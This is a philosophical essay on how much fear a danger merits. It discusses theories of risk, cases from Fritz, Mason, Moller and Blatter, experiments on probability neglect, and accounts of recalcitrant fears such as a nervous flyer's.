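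D'Arms and Jacobson's threshold for danger gives one reason to treat the skaters differently. In a passage that Mason quotes, they reserve fear for threats that merit a person's complete and immediate attention. If a harm has to be bad enough to merit fear, however likely it is, a sprained wrist may be too minor. Wrist guards could still be worth wearing, and the formula seems better suited to decisions like that. Among a thousand skaters who each face the first danger, we can expect one to lose a hand, and among a thousand who face the second, we can expect a hundred to sprain a wrist. If the figures are right, the one lost hand and the hundred sprains are equally worth preventing, but it doesn't follow that each skater should be equally afraid.

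Ebert and colleagues doubt that people normally use "risk" to mean expected harm. On a flight, the plane might crash, or you might have to sit next to an irritating person. The crash would be so much worse that its expected harm could well be greater, but it would be misleading to say that the risk of a crash is greater. *A unified theory of risk* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the badness of an event makes it riskier. Whatever "risk" means, the badness of an event clearly affects how much fear it merits. Nobody thinks an irritating neighbour merits more fear than a crash just because he is more likely.

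The other half of the formula is also in dispute. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a bomb, hidden in a populated area, that will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw. The odds against this are fourteen million to one. A second bomb will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a whole sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against this are also fourteen million to one. He still thinks the lottery bomb is far riskier, and that people would tensely await the draw but have no similar cause for alarm about the second bomb.

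On Pritchard's modal account, a risk is greater the less the actual world would have to change for the bad event to occur. A few lottery balls would only have to fall differently, but the horse, the football team and the Queen would each have to do something far-fetched. Ebert and colleagues propose a "normic" account, on which a risk is greater the more normal the event would be. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Any six lottery numbers are as normal as any other six, but the Queen suddenly speaking a sentence of Polish would need explaining. *Three conceptions of risk* presents the modal account as a replacement for the probability element in the standard analysis, and the normic account as a similar proposal. Someone who accepted either could therefore still hold that a worse outcome merits more fear.

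Ebert and colleagues gave Pritchard's two stories to 105 people. The participants tended to prefer the bomb with the three strange conditions, as Pritchard would expect, but most judged that the risk of an explosion was the same in both stories. Some may have preferred that bomb because they did not believe the stipulated probability. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a football result like the one in the story. If all three conditions were that unlikely and independent of one another, the odds against an explosion would be about 125 billion to one. Participants who doubted the stipulated figure would therefore have had good reason to worry less about that bomb, even if probability is all that counts.

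The modal account has a more serious problem as a guide to fear. No possible world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so anything that happens was at maximal risk of happening. If the ice is going to break tomorrow, the risk is already maximal, whatever anyone has measured. A defender can say that a skater with good measurements reasonably judged the risk to be low, but Ebert and colleagues point out that the judgement would still be false, whereas on the probabilistic account it could be true. Applied to fear, the modal account would make a skater's calm unfitting whenever an accident followed, which comes close to judging fears by how things turn out.

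The normic account avoids this, since abnormal things do happen, but it shares another awkward feature with the modal account. On both, the risk that at least one of several things will happen is only as great as the largest of the separate risks. Ebert and colleagues see some merit in this because it supports a common way of reasoning. People who think there is a low risk that their car will break down and a low risk of a traffic jam, and that nothing else could delay them, conclude that there is a low risk of being late. But small dangers can add up. If the chance of falling through the ice is 1 in 1,000 on each crossing, and the crossings are independent, someone who crosses a thousand times has about a 63% chance of falling in at least once. A habit of crossing therefore merits much more fear than a single trip, and neither the normic nor the modal account can explain why. Ebert and colleagues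 favour keeping the probabilistic account alongside the normic one, and it seems hard to explain how much fear a danger merits without it.

### Is a tiny chance enough?

Fritz's best-known case, Terrible Lottery, tests how small a chance can be and still merit anxiety, by which Fritz means worry of any strength about a particular possibility. Somebody has entered you in a draw against your will. One slip has your name on it and the other 999 are blank. If your slip is drawn, you must give away your most prized possessions and live in solitary confinement for three months. Otherwise nothing happens. The probability of losing is only 0.001, but if anything merits anxiety, this does. Fritz then increases the number of blank slips to 99,999, reducing the probability to 0.00001, and still finds some anxiety fitting. Anyone who disagrees can imagine a worse penalty.

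The case is good evidence that a low probability alone doesn't make anxiety a mistake, but it doesn't show how strong the anxiety should be. If anxiety should be proportional to expected harm, the draw with 100,000 slips should cause only a hundredth as much as the draw with 1,000. Someone equally terrified of both would be responding to the penalty and ignoring the odds.

Fritz draws a more ambitious conclusion. According to what Fritz calls the Simple View, anxiety is fitting whenever an outcome would be bad and the person's evidence leaves unsettled whether it will happen. You can rationally dismiss the idea that Bigfoot will murder you tonight, but not the possibility that you will one day get cancer or be hurt in a car accident, that your country will go to war within a year, or that a thief will steal your identity. The Simple View implies that each of these possibilities merits anxiety.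 Because Fritz judges anxiety relative to a person's evidence, this is a claim about warrant.

Fritz also argues that a fitting emotion is not optional. If a twinge is too little for an ecological disaster, feeling nothing can hardly be better. Anyone who goes through the day without worrying about most bad possibilities then constantly lacks fitting emotions, and Fritz uses this to argue that fit and self-interest almost always conflict. Fritz says that fit "demands" the emotion, which may be the wrong word if fittingness is a category of its own, as Berker (2022) argues in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*. But the argument needs only the claim that lacking the emotion is unfitting. Lacking it also need not be a vice, if D'Arms and Jacobson are right about the brave warrior.

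One could resist Fritz's conclusion by saying that anxiety is called for only when a danger's combined badness and probability exceed some threshold. Fritz replies with a case in which you are watching a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of slipping and permanently blinding the child in one eye. An unbreakable transparent barrier prevents you from helping. If you gave the danger your full attention and remained perfectly calm, something would be wrong with your reaction. Any plausible threshold must therefore be low enough to include this case, and Fritz thinks an ordinary news bulletin contains many possibilities that are both worse and more likely.

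This is convincing about the news, but it doesn't lower the threshold as far as Terrible Lottery does. The child's chance of injury is 50 times your chance of losing the draw with 1,000 slips, and 5,000 times your chance of losing the larger draw. A defender of the threshold could accept that the toy calls for anxiety but deny that every remote disaster does.

Another reply is that anxiety is called for only when a person is paying attention to the possibility, which would excuse most people most of the time. Fritz objects that it would also excuse someone who felt no distress about racial injustice because he was too self-centred to think about it. Even if the reply is right, anxiety could still often be called for, because people can't help noticing a great many bad possibilities. Fritz points out that anxiety requires only the thought that something might happen, while an emotion such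 as anger usually requires learning that it has.

The disagreement is partly about which emotion is meant. D'Arms and Jacobson tie fear to threats that merit complete and immediate attention, and nobody can give complete attention to cancer, war and identity theft at once. The anxiety Fritz discusses can be arbitrarily slight, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of a terrible penalty could merit a little anxiety but not fear. Appealing to Terrible Lottery to defend a strong fear therefore shows at most that a much weaker feeling would be appropriate.

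### Which part of the fear has to match?

Fear varies in how dangerous it represents something as being, how intense it feels, how strongly it holds the person's attention, and how strongly it pushes her to get away. If a fear is fitting just when it represents its object accurately, as many philosophers hold, only the first of these needs to match the actual danger.

Mason argues against this with the case of Tony. Tony's fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, yet his reaction as a whole seems out of proportion because he can attend to nothing else and is strongly motivated to get to safety. Mason adds the more familiar case of Sophie, who commits a minor faux pas and can't stop thinking about it or face going back. When a friend tells her that it wasn't that embarrassing, a large part of the criticism is about how much the incident occupies her and what it makes her want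 to do.

D'Arms has replied that Tony's attention and motivation help determine what his fear represents. He and Jacobson hold that an emotion as a whole, including its feelings, pattern of attention and motivation, appraises its object. If Tony's fear holds his attention and drives him away, it represents the object as very dangerous. On this view, Mason has misdescribed the case, because Tony's fear represents the danger inaccurately even if he believes that it is mild.

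Mason answers with an example about resentment. Someone remembers a minor offence ten years later and still feels some resentment, but it holds her attention less and gives her less urge to act. It may still represent the offence as just as serious as before. If so, how strongly an emotion holds attention and motivates action can change without any change in what the emotion represents. This is plausible, though D'Arms could reply that her opinion of the offence has stayed the same while her resentment now represents it as less serious. It is difficult to see how introspection could decide between these descriptions.

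Naar, in *The Fittingness of Emotions*, offers separate support for Mason's side by distinguishing taking a situation to be a threat from being afraid of it. A person who is afraid because she wrongly thinks there is a threat seems to make two mistakes, since she misrepresents her situation and has an emotion that it does not merit. Naar compares this with action. Someone who mistreats foreigners because he thinks badly of them has already made one mistake before he acts, and the mistreatment is a second.

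On Mason's own hybrid account, an emotion is fitting only if it both represents its object accurately and has a motivation supported by the balance of reasons of the right kind. Mason takes this motivation to include what the emotion moves a person to do, how likely it is to produce action, how much it focuses attention and prepares the body, and how readily it interrupts other activities. For fear, the relevant reasons are facts about the danger. For example, the fact that a large, aggressive dog is within reach is a reason to be motivated to get away, while the fact that a dog is a harmless golden retriever is a reason not to be.

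An emotion can also motivate someone to the right degree while misrepresenting the situation. In another of Mason's cases, Peter's guilt about betraying Sonia motivates him to make amends exactly as strongly as it should, but represents the betrayal as less serious than it was. A skater's fear could have a similar fault if it made him back away from thin ice as urgently as the danger merited, but represented the danger as trivial.

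This account has no separate test for how intense a fear feels. Mason thinks that how an emotion feels comes largely from what it represents and how it motivates, and leaves open whether people can have reasons for bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat. Suppose two skaters see the ice as equally dangerous and have the same urge to leave it, but one has a pounding heart from strong coffee. It would be odd to call his fear disproportionate because of the coffee.

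Mason allows that an emotion need not motivate action, for example when it concerns a fictional character. The same might be true for the person behind the transparent barrier. She can't help the child, so perhaps her fear only has to present the danger accurately. But most people would still expect the danger to hold her attention, which suggests that attention and motivation sometimes need to be considered separately.

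### Fear without a ruler

Even if everyone agreed on the size of a danger and on the relevant parts of fear, the sister would have no formula for working out how much fear the danger merits. Probabilities have a scale from 0 to 1, but fear has no natural unit. If she says that a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning merits mild unease, her brother can ask why it doesn't merit strong unease. Mason notes that several strengths of emotion may be proportionate to the same object.

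Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, shows why human beings could not follow a rule that fear should double whenever the danger doubles. Ten thousand deaths are far worse than ten, but nobody feels 1,000 times worse on hearing of them, or 1,000 times more scared at the prospect, because anyone who already feels terrible about ten deaths can't feel that much worse. Moller compares this to a camera that can't capture both pure black and the brightness of the sun. Hearing copes with a wide range of loudness by compressing it, and fear might do something similar, but Moller argues that no plausible compression would be enough once thousands or billions of lives are at stake.

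Moller treats this as a limit of human emotion and sees no point in looking for a reason why the later deaths should matter less. That seems right, but "proportionate" fear could still mean two things. It could mean fear that matches the danger exactly, in which case nobody's fear of a very large danger is ever proportionate. Or it could mean only that, within the range of fear people can feel, greater dangers generally frighten them more than smaller ones.

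The more modest requirement suggests using comparisons in place of the missing scale. Suppose the man calmly drives to the lake every weekend, and the drive is more dangerous than the ice. If nothing else distinguishes the two dangers, he has no good reason to be calm about the drive and terrified of the ice. His sister can see that something is wrong without knowing exactly how much fear either danger merits. This is compatible with Pál Wallin's view that fit depends on what a particular person cares about, because the man cares about the same things whether he is driving or skating.

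But the comparison doesn't show whether the man should be less afraid of the ice or more afraid of the drive. It also wouldn't reveal a mistake in someone who ranked all her dangers correctly but was terrified of every one. To criticise her, we need fixed points, such as a danger that clearly merits only slight unease and another that clearly merits terror. The niece's toe and the ecological disaster are fixed points of this kind. They can reveal very large mistakes, but they leave a wide middle region in which two reasonable people may react differently to the same ice.

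Other people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much fear a danger calls for. The man's terror looks excessive if everyone else is skating happily, but his neighbours may have grown used to a danger that has not changed.

### Fear that fades while the danger stays

Moller describes soldiers who at first jump at every bang in the trenches and later just light a cigarette. Some of them may have learned which sounds they can ignore, so their evidence has changed. A soldier who comes to believe fervently in an afterlife may also think he has less to fear from death. Moller sets aside cases like this one, where the meaning of the danger changes. The puzzle is about soldiers who know they face the same danger as before but have stopped reacting to it.

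Moller argues that their fear faded because emotions have to reset to work. Someone who stayed at the height of fear could not register new threats. This explains why fear fades, but it does not show that the danger merits less fear. Moller accepts that the calm soldier's emotions no longer fit his situation, but adds that practical reasons can outweigh reasons of fit, so the soldier has no duty to stay afraid.

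Other philosophers think that the fading can be fitting. Oded Na'aman holds that some emotions are "rationally self-consuming", meaning that having felt them for some time can make it fitting to feel them less. Grief is a leading example. Once a person has absorbed a loss, she may have responded to it as it deserves, and less grief is then appropriate.

Moller's main objection is that the facts behind the emotion remain and can properly arouse it again. A new parent is overjoyed, returns to normal after a few weeks, and months later looks at the baby and is overjoyed again. It would be strange to say that the parent no longer had reason for joy. The same is true of fear. If a shell lands near the soldier with the cigarette and his terror returns, nobody would tell him that terror was fitting only in his first month. Moller also asks why grief should fittingly fade after about three months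 instead of two hours or ten years, and suspects that defenders of the view are endorsing whatever people usually do.

Fritz describes a case in which anxiety should arguably grow over time. You learn at eight in the morning that someone you love will have a dangerous operation, and that you will hear the result just after midnight. The odds and the stakes do not change during the day, yet it seems fitting to be more anxious at midnight than at noon. This counts against the idea that anxiety generally loses its justification with time. Fritz acknowledges that the case is also awkward for the Simple View, on which fitting anxiety depends only on how bad the outcome would be and how uncertain it is.

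The sister's calm is therefore weak evidence about the ice. If she has crossed it every winter for thirty years without an accident, she may have learned that it is safe, or she may have stopped noticing a danger that is as great as ever. She can judge which is more likely from the number of crossings and accidents on the lake, not from how relaxed she feels.

### When the outcome is settled or certain

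Fear usually concerns what may happen, but people also fear what may already have happened. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) gives an example in which you have put a lot of money into one stock. Your broker calls, sounding unsettled, and says the market has just crashed. Then your phone dies. You are afraid that you have lost everything, and your fear seems clearly warranted.

Blatter shows that this is surprisingly hard to explain. Suppose danger is a chance of harm greater than 0 and less than 1. By the time the phone dies, your money is either gone or safe, so the objective chance of losing it is either 1 or 0. You know this, so you also know that there is no danger left. If fear is warranted only when your evidence supports regarding it as fitting, your fear is unwarranted after all.

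One could accept that conclusion and treat such fears as special cases. But then no fear would ever be fitting in a world where the past fixes everything that will happen, because all future harms would be settled too. One could instead say that the danger lies in consequences still to come, such as unpaid bills. Blatter thinks this fails for someone who fears that her mother was on a plane that has crashed, because she mainly fears the harm to her mother, which has already happened or never will.

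Blatter's solution is to define fitting fear in terms of warranted fear. Fear is warranted if the person's evidence justifies a credence in the harm that is neither negligible nor certain. It is fitting if it would still be warranted given ideal information. Your fear about the money is then warranted but unfitting, because with better information you would feel either relief or grief. Blatter has to limit what counts as ideal information, because someone who knew everything about the future would have no uncertainty and so no warranted fear.

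The same reasoning applies to a patient who has not opened her test result. She either has the illness or doesn't, but her fear should depend on how likely the illness is given her evidence. Telling her that the matter is already settled would not comfort her. When judging a person's fear, we should therefore measure the danger by that person's evidence, even when the facts can no longer change.

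Certainty also complicates the idea that fear should rise with probability. On Blatter's definition, a harm that is bound to happen is no longer a danger. Dread, terror or despair would suit it better than fear, though Blatter grants that this is controversial. If a prisoner's chance of execution rises from 50% to 99%, he has more to fear, but at 100%, on this view, a different emotion would suit his situation better. The distinction may be mostly a matter of words, since what he feels at 99% and at 100% could be almost identical.

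The philosopher Shelly Kagan applies the point to the fear of death. In his Yale lectures he sets three conditions for appropriate fear: its object must be bad, it must have a non-negligible chance of happening, and there must be some uncertainty about it. According to CosmoLearning's summary of the lecture, he also distinguishes fear of the process of dying from fear of death itself. A painful death is bad but uncertain, so someone with good reason to expect one can appropriately fear it. It is certain that everyone dies eventually, so by Kagan's third condition fear is the wrong response to that fact, however bad death is. He considers whether anger or sadness would be more suitable.

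The time of death is still uncertain, and dying early can be a great loss. A man of twenty-five who learns that he has a one-in-three chance of dying within a year meets all three conditions and has a great deal to fear. If he were healthy, the chance would be small, and terror would be out of proportion even though he is certain to die eventually.

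## Can someone judge a risk correctly and still fear it too much?

Grace has read the accident figures for commercial flights and believes them. She tells the man in the next seat that flying is safe. Yet for the whole two-hour flight, her heart pounds and she can think of almost nothing except crashing. Philosophers call a fear like hers recalcitrant because it persists even though she sincerely judges that there is little or no danger.

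Grace's credence that the plane will crash, her judgement of how dangerous flying is, and her fear could be inconsistent with one another. Two other passengers are just as frightened, for different reasons. Elena thinks that one flight in a hundred crashes. Her credence is far too high, but her judgement and her fear are consistent with it. Farid knows the odds as well as Grace does, but he thinks that even a minute chance of falling out of the sky, with nothing he can do about it, is a terrible danger. His fear is consistent with his judgement, so it isn't recalcitrant. If D'Arms is right that calling something dangerous means saying that it merits fear, more accident figures won't settle whether Farid or Grace is right about the danger, because they already agree about the figures.

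Fears like Grace's are common. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) points out that many people are very afraid of plane crashes, which they recognise as highly unlikely, but feel little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. It quotes the anxiety researcher David Barlow, who wrote that people with anxiety disorders are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear".

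### Feelings that barely follow the odds

Loewenstein and colleagues propose that this happens because thoughts and feelings about a risk depend on different things. When people think about a risk, they mostly consider how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. Their feelings also depend on how soon it might happen, their past experiences, and how vividly they can picture it. Grace can picture a crash just as vividly when the chance of one is one in ten million as when it is one in a thousand.

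Some evidence comes from experiments in which people waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. Researchers told them how likely the shock was and measured their heart rate and skin conductance. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people were more aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. They suggest that fear may respond to the possibility of harm rather than to its probability. However, heart rate is only a rough measure of fear, and at least one of these experiments compared a 50% chance with certainty, a much smaller difference than that between the risks of a dangerous operation and a commercial flight. Loewenstein and colleagues also acknowledge that probability has some effect on fear.

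The best-known experiments are in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one, some participants imagined taking part in a study that might give them a short, painful but harmless shock, while others imagined a possible $20 penalty instead. Each person considered only one probability and said how much they would pay to avoid the outcome. For the penalty, the median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of less than half for a chance 99 times as great.

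The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this pattern "probability neglect". In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he claims that people feeling a strong emotion concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He claims that probability affects them much less than standard theories of rational choice predict, not that they ignore it altogether. Neglecting probability can also make people too relaxed. In one study, 90% of participants said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. Over 50,000 trips, the chance comes to more than one in a hundred.

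Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, looked for the same pattern with a more realistic danger. They asked law students the most they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer. Others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, and would eat away at the internal organs. The average answers at Harvard were:

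| Description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $59 | $241 |
| Gruesome | $212 | $250 |

The gruesome description made students willing to pay almost as much to avoid the smaller risk as to avoid one ten times greater, but it hardly changed what they would pay to avoid the larger risk. Some students may have concluded from the description that this cancer was worse than most, but that should have raised both amounts. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, so the exact figures mean little.

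### How well does the evidence hold up?

In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of receiving it, 70% did. Rottenstreich and Hsee took this as evidence that emotional prizes lose less of their appeal when they become unlikely. In the only direct replication found with a clear verdict, *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. A database of replications, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists only this attempt and records it as a failure.

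That counts against the general theory, but it doesn't test the shock experiment. People hope for a kiss rather than fear it, and choosing between two prizes is a different task from deciding how much to pay to avoid one threat. Evidence from real shocks is also mixed. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries with real electric shocks as outcomes. They distorted the probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies who chose between monetary losses. People may therefore handle probabilities badly whatever is at stake, and fear may add little.

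Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, provide better support for an effect of emotion because they compared each person's choices with that same person's choices about money. Forty students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect. They then chose between drugs that carried different chances of different side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with the student's own price for it. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are:

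- fever: 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs
- insomnia: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs

By this measure the student should prefer the drug that may cause insomnia. Students chose the better option 61% of the time when the outcomes were sums of money and 49% of the time when they were side effects. They reversed their choice between the two versions of a problem nearly half the time. In a later experiment, Pachur and colleagues tracked what participants looked at and found that participants paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

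Causes other than emotion are also possible. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that a sum of money is already a number, so it is easier to combine with a probability than a side effect is. The side effects in the Basel study also included flatulence and itching, which are unpleasant but not very frightening.

All these experiments measure what people would pay or choose, which limits how well they apply to Grace. Someone could pay too much because she misunderstands small numbers, rather than because her feelings disagree with her judgement. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Most people have little sense of what any of these figures means, whether or not they are afraid.

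An experiment by Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee, who helped write *Risk as Feelings*, is more relevant because it measured judgement and feeling separately. They asked participants the most they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities of gains and losses. The worry ratings depended on them much less, and the effect was not statistically significant. This difference between judgement and feeling is a mild version of Grace's condition, though it concerns money and participants only predicted their worry.

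### Is dread a cost in its own right?

Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may be more sensible than it looks, because it also spares a person the dread of waiting for the shock. If the dread is unpleasant enough, escaping it could be worth several dollars even when the shock almost certainly won't come.

This can explain the high price at 1%, but it has trouble with the price at 99%. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also give a median of $19.86, apparently for avoiding a certain shock. Suppose that avoiding the shock is worth $13 and avoiding the dread is worth $7. People should then pay:

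- for a 1% chance: 0.01 × 13 + 7 = $7.13
- for certainty: 13 + 7 = $20
- for a 99% chance: 0.99 × 13 + 7 = $19.87

The first two predictions are very close to the medians, but the median at 99% was $10. A constant amount of dread can't produce that drop. Since different people answered at each probability, some of the drop may be due to chance.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein's shock experiment bears on the same objection. They asked Harvard law students how much they would demand to accept a shock, either straight after class or a year later. The offer was real, and if a student's price was lower than the experimenters', the deal would go ahead at the experimenters' price. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected students to ask for more if they had a year to worry. But the median price for a 1% chance of a shock was $50 in both cases, and the delay made no statistically significant difference at either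 probability tested. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that students may not have thought about how much they would worry, or students may have reasonably assumed that they would forget about it by the following week.

Even if dread accounts for much of what people pay, the dread itself still needs explaining. It would have to be nearly as bad at 1% as at much higher probabilities, and one can still ask whether a 1% chance merits it. Sunstein describes people who accept that the risk of flying is minute but stay at home because they don't want to spend the flight anxious. Given how they will feel, staying home may be a good decision, but that doesn't show that the flight merits the anxiety, just as buying a sedative wouldn't.

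### Contradiction or illusion?

It is hard to say what is wrong with Grace. According to judgementalism, an emotion either is a judgement or requires one, so anyone who fears a flight judges it dangerous. Grace would then be judging that the flight is dangerous and that it isn't. Majeed's *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions* explains why critics such as Patricia Greenspan find this too harsh. People do sometimes contradict themselves, but recalcitrant emotions are so common that judgementalism would have people flatly contradicting themselves all the time. Grace also doesn't behave like someone who has contradicted herself. If she noticed that she had written down two incompatible departure times, she would cross one out. But she noticed the conflict between her fear and her opinion years ago, and she still has both.

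One judgementalist reply, from Robert Solomon, is that a nervous flyer may fear the prospect of flying rather than flying itself. Another is that someone might hold conflicting opinions about one thing because she thinks about it in two different ways, as when a reader despises an anonymous columnist without realising that the columnist is her friend. These replies may work for some people, but they are less convincing for Grace, who knows that the flight she has just called safe is the one she is on.

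Other philosophers, including Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring, compare emotions with perceptions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. We don't call people irrational for seeing them that way. If fear is like perception in this respect, the plane appears dangerous to Grace even though she knows better, and she has made no mistake in reasoning.

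According to Majeed, Döring accepts this conclusion. Döring holds that rationality is a matter of coherence, and considers two requirements that a recalcitrant emotion might breach. The first forbids judging that something is true and also judging that it is false. Grace breaches it only if fear is a judgement. The second requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. A man who believes he ought to go walking in the Alps, but whose fear of heights stops him from intending to, breaches this requirement. Döring grants that recalcitrant emotions often have this effect, but doesn't think it is enough to make them irrational. Grace met the second requirement in any case, since she believed she ought to take the flight and took it.

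Many people find this too lenient. We don't tell someone looking at the two lines that she should either stop seeing them as unequal or change her mind about their length, but we do feel that Grace should either calm down or admit that she thinks flying is dangerous. One difference is that fear pushes people to act, so it can spoil their plans, which a misleading drawing seldom does. Another is that people can gradually change what frightens them. Both are good reasons for Grace to work on her fear. But they concern the fear's effects on her and her ability to change it, and the puzzle was whether anything is wrong with the fear as a response to the plane.

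### Being drawn to a view one has rejected

Michael Brady, whose account Majeed discusses at length, looks for a position between contradiction and illusion. Brady argues that fear inclines a person to accept that a situation is dangerous. In a recalcitrant case, she has already considered and rejected this view, so she is inclined to accept something she regards as false. She avoids contradicting herself because she does not have to give in to the inclination.

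The account fits how Grace spends the flight. She listens for changes in the engines' sound and watches the cabin crew's faces for signs of alarm. By contrast, people who know about the two lines don't usually keep checking them. Brady compares someone in Grace's state to a person getting ready for a race she sees no need to run. By her own judgment, she is wasting attention and energy she could use for something else.

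It is less clear that an inclination can be irrational if the person resists it. Someone on a diet may feel a strong pull towards a cake and leave it on the plate, and we would normally praise her. Brady can answer that the pull of the cake does not depend on any claim the dieter has rejected, since she never denied that it would taste good. Grace is inclined towards a belief, and she has no evidence to justify it. This seems right, but it makes her fault rather small, since she would be much more irrational if she let the fear persuade her.

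Brady later gave a simpler explanation, that a recalcitrant emotion is irrational because nothing about its object is a good enough reason for it. But the same is true of Elena's fear, and she believes that one flight in a hundred crashes. Brady's explanation therefore shows what is wrong with being terrified of a safe flight, but not what is odd about being terrified of a flight one believes to be safe.

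### Automatic fear

The philosopher Paul Griffiths asked what causes recalcitrant emotions. On his account, an emotion can arise through a slow process that depends on the person's beliefs or through a fast, automatic one that is largely unaffected by them. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux traced two corresponding pathways for fear in the brain. In the faster one, signals from the senses reach the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, without first passing through the cortex. A person may therefore flinch from a snake before she has consciously seen it or formed a belief about it.

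This explains how someone can be afraid without judging that she is in danger. As Majeed points out, it does not explain the conflict between fear and judgment. If the snake startles a hiker who has no views about snakes, her fear is just as automatic, but it doesn't conflict with any judgment of hers. The cause of an attitude also doesn't settle whether it is rational. Dan's dream explains why he held his belief about the ice, but it doesn't make that belief rational.

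In a shorter essay, *'Irrational emotions' and their cognitive impenetrability*, Majeed (2018) argues that Griffiths had answered a different question, namely why such emotions are so stubborn. In Majeed's example, you go salsa dancing with your date, who then partners a good-looking man neither of you has met. You know that swapping partners is the custom there and means nothing. A flash of jealousy would arguably be irrational, but it is recalcitrant only if it continues despite what you know. On Majeed's view, an emotion is stubborn to the extent that the person's beliefs cannot influence the process behind it. A 2012 experiment by Kateri McRae and colleagues gives this some support. When people tried to change an emotion by reinterpreting the situation, they had less success if the emotion was a direct response to something they perceived than if it came from thinking about it. In the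 first case, reinterpretation could even strengthen the negative feeling.

If this applies to Grace, repeating the accident figures to her during take-off may be useless or worse. But it probably applies to only part of her fear. The roar of the engines might frighten her automatically, but the dread that began when she booked the ticket came from thinking about the flight, and it may be more open to argument.

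### Several faults under one name

Majeed concludes that philosophers have been trying to explain too much at once, because the term "recalcitrant emotion" covers importantly different cases. An emotion may be groundless, meaning that it does not rest on any judgement about its object. It may also conflict with a judgement. These can occur separately or together. Suppose you believe that Fido, your neighbour's dog, is harmless, but you still fear him. Your fear might be an automatic reaction that involves no judgement, or it might rest on an unconscious judgement that he is dangerous. Majeed thinks that the second case is more irrational, because your judgements contradict each other.

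In Greenspan's original example, the person who fears all dogs was once bitten by a rabid one. Majeed thinks this fear is far more reasonable than fear of a dog that the person simply judges to be harmless. The bite does make the fear easier to understand. But if she knows that Fido is healthy and gentle, the old bite is no evidence that he is dangerous, so her fear seems excusable rather than warranted.

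Critics add to the confusion by applying different standards. Majeed lists Döring's two requirements and adds three from de Sousa: that the emotion represents the world correctly, that it performs its function, and that it suits the kind of situation from which people learn that emotion. A critic can apply each of the five standards from the outside or from the point of view of the person who has the emotion, which gives at least ten ways to call a recalcitrant emotion irrational. People who say that judgementalism makes Grace too irrational and that the comparison with perception makes her not irrational enough assume that they know how irrational she is. Majeed doubts that anyone's intuitions are so precise.

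Majeed suggests a requirement specific to these cases, which is that someone whose emotion conflicts with their judgement should revise one or the other. Since nobody can revise a fear on the spot, the requirement makes sense only if it allows people time to change what they are disposed to fear. Majeed considers this a promising start, but also takes seriously the possibility of giving up the search for a single explanation.

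For Grace, giving it up would not be much of a loss. Her fear is disproportionate to the danger, and it is unwarranted because she has good evidence that the danger is tiny. It is also useless, since she can't do anything about the plane. Elena's fear is disproportionate and useless too, but it rests on a false estimate. Unlike Elena, Grace has accepted the evidence against her fear and is still afraid. This makes her better informed than Elena, and it would be strange if it also made her more irrational overall.

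### When the danger is small but real

Philosophers' examples usually involve a harmless dog or a safe flight, where the fear and the judgement seem to contradict each other. Most real dangers don't involve such a contradiction. The woman whose operation kills one patient in fifty accepts that figure and thinks it merits serious worry but not terror, yet she is terrified.

She judges the operation to be dangerous, but she fears it more than her own judgement of the risk warrants. This mismatch is easy to miss because people do die from this operation.

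Each of the theories needs some adjustment to cover her. Judgementalists would have to say that her terror includes the judgement that the operation is *extremely* dangerous, which contradicts her opinion that it is moderately so. On the comparison with perception, she is like someone who sees a real line as three times its actual length. Brady's account has to change more. Some of her attention to the danger is useful, for example if it leads her to ask how often this surgeon's patients die. She is like someone training for a much longer race than the one she has to run. She accepts that the operation is dangerous and rejects only the view that it is as dangerous as it feels.

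She may never have rejected that view, because she may have no settled opinion about how much fear a 2% risk of death merits. Fear has no scale for measuring the right amount. If she has no such opinion, her terror doesn't conflict with anything definite she believes, even if it is too strong. Comparisons can reveal a conflict, as with the man who drives calmly to the lake. If she considers her husband's heart disease the greater danger but lies awake only over the operation, she is more afraid of the danger she herself ranks lower.

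In Mason's example, Tony's fear represents a danger as mild but takes over his attention completely. If the woman's fear is like his, it does not incline her to believe anything false about the operation. It conflicts only with her view of how much of her week the operation should take up. Brady's point about wasted effort still applies to her, but the point about being drawn to a rejected view does not.

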